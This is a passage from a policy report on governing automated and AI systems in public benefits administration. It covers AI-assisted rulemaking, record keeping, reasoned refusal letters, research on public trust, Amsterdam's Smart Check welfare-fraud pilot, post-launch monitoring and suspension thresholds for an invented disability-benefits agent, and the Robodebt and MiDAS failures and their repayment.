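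Those supporters can point to Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright*, which notes that DOGE's presentation of its own tool left every decision to policy and legal staff, though the foundation also asks whether agencies will follow that in practice. There is reason to doubt that they will. The Center for Progressive Reform, which favours stronger regulation, describes a process in which the AI's recommendations were presumed correct and staff had to justify any disagreement in writing. This makes agreeing the quickest way to finish the work. An agency that wants independent judgement should ask for written reasons whether staff agree or disagree.

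The main legal disagreement is over whether judges will examine how an agency wrote a rule, beyond the published text. Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, think this is unlikely if the agency weighs the evidence, answers the important comments and explains its reasoning coherently in the published rule. They accept that evidence of heavy AI use could count against an agency whose reasons already look suspicious. McFerran's objection is strongest where the AI output is used as evidence. If an agency uses a model to count comments and claims that 60% of commenters opposed a proposal, it has to defend that count as it would any other model's output. A court can judge an argument on its own if the agency used AI only to improve the wording.

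Challengers may never learn which of these happened. Dooling points out that agencies don't acknowledge AI use in specific rules and that AI-written text can pass unnoticed (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). Court review is therefore a weak safeguard unless agencies disclose their use of AI. Jones and Ünel recommend that agencies publish which model they used, at what stage, with what inputs, and how staff checked the output. Skerry (2026), writing for the campaign group Public Citizen, goes further and opposes any use of AI in federal rulemaking.

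A complete ban would also rule out harmless uses, such as asking a model to find weaknesses in a draft. A better limit, from Ascher's essay on first principles, is that agencies should not use a model's output when checking it would take as much effort as doing the work themselves. A lawyer can check a model's claim that a rule fits one court decision, but would struggle to check that it fits every relevant decision. Ascher is unsure about using models to summarize public comments, since a court can strike down a rule if the agency missed an important comment. He suggests testing a model on the comments from past rules, where the agency can compare the model's output with its own analysis.

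### What to keep on file

The judgment on the cancelled grants was unusually detailed, partly because Fox's question and ChatGPT's answers survived in spreadsheets. Other agencies may not keep such material. Under the National Archives' August 2026 *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using AI does not automatically create a federal record. Whether US agencies have to keep a prompt or an answer depends mainly on what they do with it. Material is more likely to be a record if officials relied on it for a decision, shared it or saved it in an agency system.

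This is reasonable for much everyday use, since nobody needs a permanent copy of every abandoned search. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that the US government had more than 3.4 million AI users in May. But each agency decides for itself what counts as a record. The guidance also lets agencies destroy an "intermediary" record, one they used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. An agency might classify an agent's draft as intermediary and delete it once the official has signed the decision, before the claimant has had time to appeal.

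That would be a mistake even if it were lawful. The National Archives also expects agencies' records policies to protect the rights of people affected by their decisions, and a claimant can't show that an official copied the agent's error if the draft no longer exists. For each claim, the benefits agency should keep:

- the agent's draft, including any version the official rejected;
- the version of the model and the instructions it followed;
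- the list of documents the agent opened and those the official opened;
- the official's changes, reasons and final letter.

The operating log may already hold some of this, but engineers may delete old entries to save space, so the agency should copy what it needs into the claim file. At about 100 kilobytes each, 40,000 claims a year would take up only four gigabytes. The agency should keep these records for as long as anyone can appeal or seek compensation. It should also keep the old model available for that period if the supplier allows it, because the saved instructions are of limited use if a file has to be rerun on a different model.

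### One refusal, written two ways

Suppose that Mr Doyle, a former delivery driver with a damaged knee, claims disability benefit from the invented agency, and the official decides to refuse. The agent could produce a letter like this in seconds:

> Dear Mr Doyle,
>
> We have reviewed all the available evidence and decided that you do not meet the criteria for disability benefit. We recognise that your condition presents significant challenges, but the evidence as a whole indicates that you can still do suitable work. You have the right to appeal this decision.

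The letter is polite and grammatical, and the agency could send it to almost anyone it refused. Mr Doyle can't tell which evidence counted against him, whether a person read it or how to appeal. A usable letter is longer:

> Dear Mr Doyle,
>
> I have refused your claim for disability benefit. Under section 12 of the Disability Benefit Act, we can pay you only if your health prevents you from doing your past work and any other work you could adjust to, given your age, education and experience.
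>
> I accept that you can't go back to delivery driving. Your surgeon wrote on 3 March that you can't walk more than 100 metres or lift more than 10 kilograms (page 88).
>
> I think you could do work that is mostly seated. You told me by phone on 9 June that you can sit for about an hour before your knee hurts. Your physiotherapist noted on 20 May that you sat through a 50-minute assessment without extra pain (page 131). You also spent eight months as a telephone booking clerk in 2021 (page 14).
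>
> Your GP wrote on 2 June that you are unfit for any work (page 147). I gave this less weight because your GP did not explain what would stop you doing a seated job.
>
> An AI agent read your file before I did and recommended refusal. Its draft left out your GP's letter. I read that letter and the other pages listed here myself, and I am responsible for this decision.
>
> New evidence could change the result. For example, your GP could explain how long you can sit, or how often treatment would keep you off work.
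>
> You can appeal to the Benefits Tribunal free of charge until 14 July, using the enclosed form or by calling the number above. If you ask me, I will send you the agent's draft and the list of documents it opened.
>
> R. Khan, claims official

Mr Doyle may still disagree, but he now knows what to argue. He could ask his GP for a fuller letter, or point out that few employers would let a booking clerk leave the desk every hour. The tribunal can see that the case depends on how long Mr Doyle can sit and how much weight Khan gave the GP's letter. It can also check the records to see whether Khan made the phone call and opened page 147.

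The agent could also write the second letter, including the sentences about what Khan thinks. The specific details would make a careless decision look careful. Software can fill in the legal test, the deadline and the tribunal's address, but the official should write the paragraphs that weigh the evidence. If that takes ten minutes for each of 20,000 refusals a year, the agency needs another 3,333 hours of staff time, or a little over two full-time officials.

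## Involving the public and earning justified trust

Mr Doyle might trust the invented agency more after reading a letter that sets out its reasons. A warm letter that hid a mistake might also increase his trust, but it would leave him worse off because he would be less likely to appeal. According to *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review in psychology, computer scientists hope people will trust the AI they build because trust leads to adoption.

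A public agency should aim for trust that is justified. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that people should trust the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy, so more trust is not an improvement in itself. Trust in the disability agent would be justified if its recommendations were accurate enough for the job, the agency corrected mistakes, and people outside the agency could find out if either of these changed. Most claimants would depend on tribunals, auditors, welfare advisers and journalists to find out for them. If one of these found a serious fault, trust ought to fall, but an agency that had made trust its target would be tempted to treat the finding as bad publicity.

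Public approval can be a poor guide to how well a system performs. In *Governing algorithmic decisions*, Waldman and Martin asked 294 Americans to each rate the legitimacy of 30 cases in which a computer program made a government decision, on a scale from −100 to +100. When the stated error rate rose by ten percentage points, the score fell by 10.8 points on average. The score was 11.1 points higher when the organisation had hired a professional to oversee the decision than when it had only notified citizens. Mentioning a supervisor therefore offset the loss in legitimacy from one extra wrong decision in every ten, although nothing in the cases suggested that the supervisor corrected any. Since human reviewers can add as many errors as they remove, an agency could win this approval while its decisions got worse.

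### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried hard to deserve the public's trust in Smart Check, a model it began designing in 2019 to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Caseworkers already did this, but more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing. Even these investigations could be unpleasant, since investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes, and payments may be delayed. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year. The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which reproduces an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

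Smart Check was a scoring model, much simpler than an AI agent. It used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, such as their assets and any earlier benefits, and was trained on 3,400 past investigations. The city chose a type of model that lets people see how each piece of information affects the score. It also left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid details, such as postcodes, that could stand in for them.

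The city listed further safeguards in *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. One employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigation, a second would investigate and a third would decide the claim. Staff would have training and written instructions to guard against automation bias. The city also assessed the effects on privacy and human rights. The consulting firm Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and its Personal Data Commission approved the project.

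The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. It had defined a fair model as one that wrongly flagged the same share of applicants in every group. The first version did not meet that standard. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, it wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% of those with it. It was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

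A different definition of fairness reverses the first of these results. The model flagged about 53 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants and 35 of every 100 Dutch ones. Of those flagged, 33% of the non-Dutch and 40% of the Dutch were flagged wrongly, so a flag was weaker evidence against a Dutch person. If groups differ in the share of their applications that have real problems, reducing one of these gaps tends to widen the other. The city chose its definition because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice is defensible, but it is about values, and data scientists have no special authority to make it.

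To correct the bias, the city retrained the model with more weight on past cases of Western applicants with real problems and non-Western applicants without them. This removed most of the gap by nationality. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that equal treatment of migrants overall could still hide unfair treatment of migrant women. Lighthouse Reports later found a similar problem with parents. The model had already wrongly flagged them more often than other people, and correcting for nationality widened that gap. The city had not checked whether applicants had children.

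### The objections and the pilot

The people the model would score had formal representation through the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups. City staff presented Smart Check to the council in late 2021 and met with it twice more. In March 2022, the council advised the city to stop. According to the city's account on Openresearch.amsterdam, the council objected that variables such as year of birth were discriminatory, that the city was using too much personal data to catch a few irregularities, and that the public had no democratic control over such algorithms. The council estimated that around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

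The city removed age and some other variables, then carried on. This did not answer the council's question, which was whether the city should profile every applicant to find a small number of cases. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" about the benefit system, and he may be right that it would not have. Elected city councillors learned of the project only in March 2023, when the pilot was about to begin.

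In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model. Lighthouse Reports found that Smart Check mostly led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The extra flags probably came from a badly set threshold. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The bias had also changed direction, and nobody has a good explanation for why. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than others.

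The city's account is more favourable. It reported that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and wrongly flag fewer people, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The disagreement is hard to settle because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so there was nothing to compare it with. The journalists also had to rely on totals the city calculated for them, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

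It may be fair to call the bias "inconclusive." Suppose the model wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, a relative difference of 22%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in six. If the rates were 30% and 36.6%, the relative difference would be the same, but chance would be a poor explanation.

The project team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. De Zwart recommended ending it, because it risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown it was necessary. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination, which had been a condition of going ahead. The city council agreed the following April. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

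### Did the safeguards work?

There is a good case that they did. The city set a condition, tested whether it could meet that condition and stopped when it could not. The pilot lasted a few months, while the Dutch childcare benefits scandal went on for six years and led to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents. Amsterdam also gave journalists several versions of the model, which is how outsiders learned about its faults.

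De Zwart thinks the project should never have begun. In his view, the city used every tool that responsible AI experts recommend and still continued with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". Applicants in the pilot faced real investigations. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, discussed with a colleague whether the money could have paid for staff to contact residents in person.

The first reading is right about how the project ended, and the second is right about how it started. Groot Wassink told the council that he would have found a biased pilot very difficult to justify and that other parties would rightly have criticised him, which is accountability in Bovens's sense. But the council could have debated the recipients' letter in March 2022, before the city had tested anything. It might still have approved a pilot, but Smart Check would then have had a democratic mandate.

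Neither reading justifies the old process. The city returned to it even though its own tests had found bias there. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said recipients had always considered it discriminatory. Amsterdam promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times. The wider argument also continues, and in May 2026 a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling (NL Times, *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt*, 2026).

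### What changes people's acceptance

Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, tested people's reactions to a refused visa and to a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the decision did more to increase trust than opening the algorithm to inspection, although the effects differed between the two cases. FORRT's replication atlas, in its entry *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Fang and colleagues in 2025, with a mixed result. Explanations increased trust again, but so did access to the algorithm.

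Even a poor explanation may increase trust, though. In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) built a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use and tested it on samples of 717 and 1,005 people. Any kind of explanation raised trust and made people more likely to follow the system's recommendation. The researchers suggest that people may respond to the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. If so, Mr Doyle's vague letter might have reassured him almost as well as the useful one.

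People also like to know that a human is involved. Naomi Aoki found this in an online experiment in Japan, published in 2021, about using AI to prepare nursing care plans. Assuring people that humans were still part of the decision raised their trust. In Waldman and Martin's study, the average scores were:

| How the decision was made | Average legitimacy score |
|---|---|
| Computer program, with a professional overseeing it | +8.9 |
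| Computer program, with notice to citizens | −3.9 |
| People, without a program | −8.7 |
| Computer program, with neither oversight nor notice | −26.4 |

Oversight also made more difference for more important decisions. Compared with notice alone, it added 19 points for parole and 13 for health services, but only about 2 for choosing which potholes to fix, which could be chance. The participants came from an online marketplace and did not represent the American public. They were also judging decisions with error rates of 10% to 50%, so the low score for human decisions does not prove that people prefer supervised software to a competent official.

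Paperwork and general reassurance seem to do less to earn trust. *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022), a companion study of decisions by companies, found that notices and impact statements did not generally make decisions seem more legitimate. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a study in which general information about ethical AI had little effect on trust. People's existing views of privacy, government and AI predicted their answers better.

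Those existing views differ between people who claim benefits and people who don't. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, surveyed 3,249 people in the US and UK. In two of their three studies, people chose between a public servant and a faster AI program that wrongly refused more claims, on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Claimants scored 5.9 points closer to the public servant than non-claimants did in the US, and 5.7 points closer in the UK.

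Non-claimants also overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI, by 6.4 points in the US and 4.2 in the UK, where participants earned money for accurate guesses. Knowing a claimant did not measurably improve their guesses. These differences are modest but all in the same direction, and a survey of the general public would mostly record the views of people who will never deal with the agent.

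In the British study, telling people they could appeal to a human also made no significant difference to their preferences. Extra wrongful refusals were more strongly associated with lost trust in government than slower decisions were. British participants would accept an increase of about five percentage points in wrongful refusals for each week saved, and Americans 2.4 points, but the two surveys offered different waiting times and error rates. An agency should not use either figure to set a pass mark.

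*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviewer collects people's experiences of a policy issue and a display shows these experiences alongside predicted support for each policy. In a randomised experiment with 181 people, everyone encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who used the display still rated the process as more legitimate and understood other people better. Such a display could help an agency explain a hard choice honestly, but it could also make a bad choice easier to accept.

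Almost all of this evidence records what people say about hypothetical situations. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues came closest to measuring behaviour by also checking whether people followed the advice, but nobody's benefit depended on it. Dong and colleagues warn that distrust could deter eligible people from applying, but their surveys could not test this.

The invented agency could measure behaviour directly. Suppose it writes two versions of its refusal letter, both with full reasons, and sends each to 2,000 people chosen at random. After the first version, 200 people appeal and 60 win. After the second, 160 appeal and 90 win. Both groups should contain about the same number of wrong refusals, so the second letter is better at helping people with a good case recognise it. People could easily have rated the first letter higher in a satisfaction survey.

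### Registers, assessments, panels and committees

Agencies have four common ways to open a system to the public, and none of them normally gives the public the power to stop it.

A public register shows that a system exists, but the agency writes the entry and can ignore any reaction to it. Britain has required central government departments to publish records under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard since 2024, as a matter of policy rather than law. By January 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee could find only 33 records, though departments have published more since. American inventories also have gaps. Published entries can also mislead. Amsterdam last edited its entry on Smart Check in September 2025, almost two years after stopping the pilot. The entry lists the system as "out of use", but it still contains the claims that the model treats most groups more equally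 than caseworkers do and picks cases better than staff do. It includes no results from the pilot.

A register also doesn't show people their own file, which may be what they want most. A thesis by Kersing (2026) quotes Ceylan, who has experience of the Dutch welfare system and wants to see "everything the municipality knows". This would help people catch outdated records. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, gives the example of someone who once had too many assets to qualify for a benefit but no longer does. If the municipality has not updated its records, an algorithm will use the old figure, and the applicant is the person most likely to notice.

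An impact assessment contains more detail than a register entry, including the risks the agency expected. Outsiders can later compare these with what happened. Whoever approves the system decides what to do about the risks, so the assessment has little effect if that person has already made up their mind. Agencies also publish assessments inconsistently. Bits of Freedom had to file information requests with ten Dutch municipalities to get impact assessments and bias analyses published.

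Citizen panels can change a system's design more easily than they can stop the system. Amsterdam's Participation Council got variables removed but could not stop the pilot. The city abolished the council in early 2024 because an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024, official notice). Its successor has up to 12 seats, and at least six must go to clients or representatives of client organisations under an amendment to its rules (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet*, 2025). Representatives could fill all six, so the rule doesn't guarantee a seat to anyone who currently depends on the benefit.

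Standing ethics committees have more expertise and see many projects, so they can notice when an agency repeats a mistake. They usually only advise. In England, a committee of outside experts and residents reviews data projects for West Midlands Police and publishes its papers, while the chief constable makes the decisions. In 2020, the committee opposed continuing with the existing version of a model for predicting serious violence, after the developers found a coding error that had made it look much more accurate than it was. But experts can also miss what matters to the people affected. For example, Amsterdam's Personal Data Commission approved Smart Check, which the recipients did not support.

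### When the invented agency should consult

The benefits agency could set up a panel of 24 people, 16 of them current or recent claimants. These claimants should include some people the agency has refused. Paying each member £150 a day for six days a year would cost £21,600 annually, far less than Amsterdam spent on Smart Check. A panel this small can't represent everyone who claims, so the agency should also survey claimants separately from the general public. It should consult the panel three times before the agent handles a real claim.

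| When | Question for the panel | What the agency must be willing to drop |
|---|---|---|
| Before signing a contract | Should the agent recommend outcomes, or only list and summarise the evidence? | The recommendations, or the whole project |
| Before testing | Which errors do the most harm, and which records may the agent read? | A source of data, or a pass mark that is too low |
| After testing, before launch | Are the results good enough for each group of claimants? | The launch |

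The panel's first meeting is the most important and should take place before the agency commits to a supplier, because an agency that has already committed £2 million will find it hard to accept advice not to buy the agent. If the agency can't wait, it needs a contract that it can leave cheaply. The panel should also see how often officials make mistakes without the agent. The agency should explain at the start what the panel can't change, such as the legal test for the benefit.

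The panel can't take over the director's power to approve the agent either, but the director can agree in advance to publish a reply to each recommendation. If the panel advises against the whole project and the director wants to continue, the agency should send the panel's advice and the director's reply to the parliamentary committee that oversees it before signing anything. This would give the committee a chance to review both documents first, which Amsterdam's councillors didn't have.

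Dropping a function usually has drawbacks, which the agency should also put to the panel. Suppose the panel says that software should not judge how much weight a claimant's account of pain deserves. The agency could restrict the agent to listing the pages that mention pain and leave the judgement to officials. If that added ten minutes to each of 15,000 claims a year, the agency would need another 2,500 hours of work, or nearly two full-time officials. Members might accept a longer wait for everyone to keep that restriction, or they might prefer to apply it only when the medical evidence and the claimant's account conflict.

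## Monitoring the system, stopping it and repairing harm

The test results apply to the disability agent as it was before launch. After launch, the supplier updates the model, Parliament changes the law and officials get used to the drafts. The invented agency therefore has to keep measuring the agent's performance, and it should decide in advance which results would make it stop using the agent.

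### What to watch after launch

| What the agency measures | What should worry it | What could mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found when specialists recheck accepted drafts | More wrong outcomes than before | 100 files a quarter contain only about two errors, so a doubling could be chance |
| Overrides | A clear move away from the usual 10% | Fewer overrides could mean better drafts or less careful officials |
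| Appeals | The tribunal overturns more refusals than normal | Results arrive months after the decision |
| Differences between groups | One group loses more claims, or wins more appeals, than before | Figures for small groups jump around |
| Changes by the supplier | The agent gives new answers on old files | The supplier may not announce a change |
| The agent's influence | The draft determines more of the officials' answers | The agent's job description may be unchanged |

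Planted errors help explain a change in the override rate. If the rate falls from 10% to 5% and officials also catch fewer planted errors, they are probably checking less carefully. If they catch as many as before, the drafts have probably improved.

The quickest way for the agency to detect a change in the agent is to rerun it each week on 600 closed files and count the recommendations that differ. If 4% normally differ between runs, the agency should expect about 24. More than 38 would be very unlikely by chance, so the agency would know within days that something had changed, even if the supplier had said nothing. It can also check whether the new recommendations are worse.

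Each year, the agency can repeat its experiment with reversed recommendations to measure how much the agent's drafts influence decisions. If the draft determined the answer in 45% of files, up from 30%, the agent would have moved closer to deciding claims, even though nobody had given it a new task.

### Changes that need fresh approval

The agent needs new tests and a new signature from the director after any change to its model, instructions, tools, data or task, to the claimants it covers, or to the time officials have for review. An agent that starts by listing documents might later summarise them, then recommend outcomes, and eventually award simple claims, and each step needs separate approval.

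A change in the law should trigger the same process, even if the software stays the same. Australia learned this from its Targeted Compliance Framework, a largely automated system that penalises job seekers who repeatedly miss appointments or other compulsory tasks. Until April 2022, the law required officials to reduce or cancel payments after persistent failures without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then gave officials a choice, so someone had to consider the person's circumstances. But the software continued to cancel payments automatically. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that these cancellations were unlawful and affected 964 people.

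Quality checks missed the problem because they were based on the assumption that the automated process complied with the law. In the department responsible, the legal team thought the policy team understood the amendment, and the policy team had not fully briefed the lawyers on the automation.

Repairs also need testing. Two earlier faults in the same system had kept people in its penalty stage too long, and the fixes caused a third fault, which wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people. The Ombudsman advises agencies to test a system every time they modify it. The agency should test even urgent fixes to the disability agent, and keep the affected function switched off until the tests are complete.

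### An alarm based on appeals

Suppose the tribunal decides 400 appeals against the invented agency each quarter and normally overturns 12% of the decisions, or 48. The standard error, which measures how much the rate varies by chance, is √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 400), or about 1.6 percentage points. A limit set three standard errors above 12% would be about 17%. If nothing had changed, the rate would exceed that limit in about one quarter in 500.

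If the rate reaches 18%, or 72 successful appeals, the agency should suspend the agent's recommendations or start an urgent review. A new court ruling or better legal help for claimants could also explain the increase. If the director keeps the agent running during the review, they should give written reasons.

Small groups need a longer period. With only 40 appeals a quarter from people with a mental illness, the limit would be about 27%. Combining four quarters lowers it to about 20%, but the agency then takes longer to notice a problem.

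An agency could keep its overturn rate down by conceding strong appeals before a hearing, so it should count these concessions as lost appeals. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) recommends that senior executives receive quarterly figures on settlements and withdrawals as well as overturned decisions. None of the four Australian agencies it examined had a public, agency-wide plan for learning from appeals.

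The alarm comes late because most people don't appeal. If the agency refuses 5,000 claims a quarter and receives 400 appeals, only 8% of refusals are appealed. If people with a good case are no more likely to appeal than anyone else, the 24 extra successful appeals suggest that the agency wrongly refused about 300 people, 276 of whom did not appeal.

Appeals also take time, with a median of 16 weeks in 2023–24 for cases involving Services Australia, the country's benefits agency. If a supplier's update damaged the disability agent in January, the July–September figures might be the first to show it clearly. The agency would have decided 30,000 claims by the time those figures arrived.

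The signal can be much weaker than this. In the University of Sydney's *Unraveling robodebt* (2023), law professor Terry Carney says Australia's appeals tribunal dealt with just 0.05% of the false debts created by a scheme called Robodebt. At that rate, the invented agency would get two or three appeals a quarter, too few to set a useful statistical limit. But a single ruling that the agency's method is unlawful should reach its most senior lawyer within days, whatever the overturn rate.

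### How Robodebt created false debts

Robodebt used a simple calculation, not AI. Australia's Department of Human Services compared the income people had reported while on benefits with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed and the person could not explain why, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year. If this average was too high for the benefit the person had received, the system created a debt.

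Benefits depended on what someone earned in each fortnight. Suppose a shop worker earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, or A$26,000, then lost the job and spent the next six months on benefit, correctly reporting no earnings. Averaging the A$26,000 over the year's 26 fortnights would wrongly show earnings of A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the system would calculate an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850. A 10% penalty would bring the false debt to A$6,435.

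A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to demand documents and hear witnesses, investigated the scheme. According to its overview in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), officials had previously reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year by hand, asking employers for details when necessary. The new scheme was meant to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. It made recipients disprove the debts, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online.

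In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact. The department still launched the online system fully in September 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to create debts for 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online process.

### The warnings and who could have acted

The government received clear legal warnings for almost five years.

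| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which oversaw benefits policy, said averaging might conflict with the law | Ministers learned in early 2015 that the law would need to change, but the proposal for Cabinet said it would not |
| From 2016 | Tribunal members rejected debts based on averaging | Officials corrected those cases and kept using the method |
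| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice said averaging was not permissible | Nobody finalised the advice or acted on it |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers said averaging could not prove a debt in a case before the Federal Court | The department recalculated that person's debt as zero and sought more advice |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, reached a similar conclusion | The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

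Tribunal members were not satisfied with averaged debts in 431 cases and accepted averaging in 114, according to the Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, so 79% of these rulings went against the department. A minister put the first figure at 424, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The Royal Commission found that the 114 rulings that accepted averaging had not considered the relevant law. The rulings against the department would have set off an alarm like the invented agency's, but neither department had a system for reviewing tribunal rulings. The department running the scheme did not appeal to a higher level of the tribunal. First-level rulings were unpublished, so other claimants could not easily use them.

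The ministers responsible could have stopped the scheme, and the heads of the two departments could have insisted on proper legal advice. The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme in early 2017, when newspapers had reported many wrong debts and a suicide. Ministers instead defended it and attacked its critics.

The tribunal could only decide the cases brought to it. The Ombudsman could investigate the whole scheme but depended on what officials disclosed. Officials first gave him only a new legal opinion that supported averaging as a last resort. When he pressed for earlier advice, they gave him the 2014 warning with an untrue explanation of why it no longer applied. His April 2017 report said the system raised accurate debts based on the available information, and ministers then cited it as proof that the scheme was lawful.

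The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* later examined six people referred by the Royal Commission. It found that one had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman, and another by misleading officials preparing the Cabinet proposal. It cleared the other four. It did not refer the two to prosecutors because it lacked enough evidence admissible in a criminal court.

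Better testing would have fixed some of Robodebt's technical faults, such as counting the same earnings twice. It would not have fixed the main problem, because lawyers and tribunal members had already found it and the people with the power to stop the scheme did not act on their warnings. An agency using an AI agent could find this kind of problem harder to fix, since a fault in the agent may be much harder to demonstrate than an arithmetic error.

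### Repayment in Australia and Michigan

In 2020, the Australian government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. A class action brought them roughly A$112 million more in 2022. Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement* explains that these payments were similar to the interest people could have earned on the money they had repaid.

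The claimants' lawyers appealed that settlement in 2024, and the government agreed to pay another A$475 million for the harm it had caused. The Federal Court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who choose a fixed payment should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027. Individually assessed payments should start in mid-2028, more than 11 years after the first wave of debts. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports about 125,000 registered claimants, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each. People who did not register by May 2026 will not receive a share.

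Michigan also took years to repay people. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state's unemployment agency wrongly collected money from people after an automated system called MiDAS accused them of fraud. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024) reports that MiDAS accused tens of thousands of people and automatically added large fines. The state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the system's conclusions.

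Claimants sued in 2015, and a court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024. About 3,000 people shared it (Carr (2024), *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*), an average of about $6,700 each before any deductions. The agency had initially estimated that the system affected more than 40,000 people. The judge congratulated the lawyers on recovering at least 100% for those they could represent, but noted that the state's Supreme Court had limited which people they could represent (MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024)). Some of the others may have got their money back in other ways, but a class action is still a slow and incomplete way to find people whose names are in the agency's own records.

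### Stopping the disability agent

Australia's cancellations of job-seeker payments show that an agency can take months to act after it suspects a problem. Outside lawyers warned the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) in September 2023. The department took almost six weeks to formally seek advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations in July. If the 964 cancellations were spread evenly over time, about 350 happened during that delay. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped at the first warning, but concluded that it should have acted without delay once it had the draft. Another 45 people lost payments under a related rule after the decision to pause.

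The invented agency can settle the main questions before launch:

1. The assurer, the agent owner and the director can each suspend the agent without asking the others. Only the director can restart it, and only after the assurer reports that it has passed new tests.
2. They must suspend the affected function if the weekly test finds more than 38 changed recommendations, or if a tribunal or legal adviser concludes that the method is probably unlawful. An overturn rate above 17% requires suspension or an urgent review.
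3. Staff cancel the agent's access and withdraw its waiting drafts. They then check that no other program is still producing the same result.
4. Officials continue deciding claims from the files.
5. The agency tells the ombudsman within a week, publishes a notice and starts looking for the people affected.

Setting the conditions for a pause early makes it easier to stop a system, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check. The conditions should reflect the effects of a pause. Pausing cancellations keeps money going to job seekers, some of whom may not qualify, while pausing the disability agent delays payments to eligible people. The agency might therefore stop the disability agent from recommending outcomes but let it continue to list documents, if the fault does not affect the lists.

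Continuing by hand takes many more people. If an official needs an hour to decide a claim without a draft, nine officials who each have six hours a day for claims can decide 54 a day, but the agency receives 160. After four weeks, more than 2,100 claims would be waiting. The agency could borrow trained staff, decide the most urgent claims first and make provisional payments where the law allows. Officials should also decide some claims without drafts every week, or they may forget how.

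### Finding people and reopening their claims

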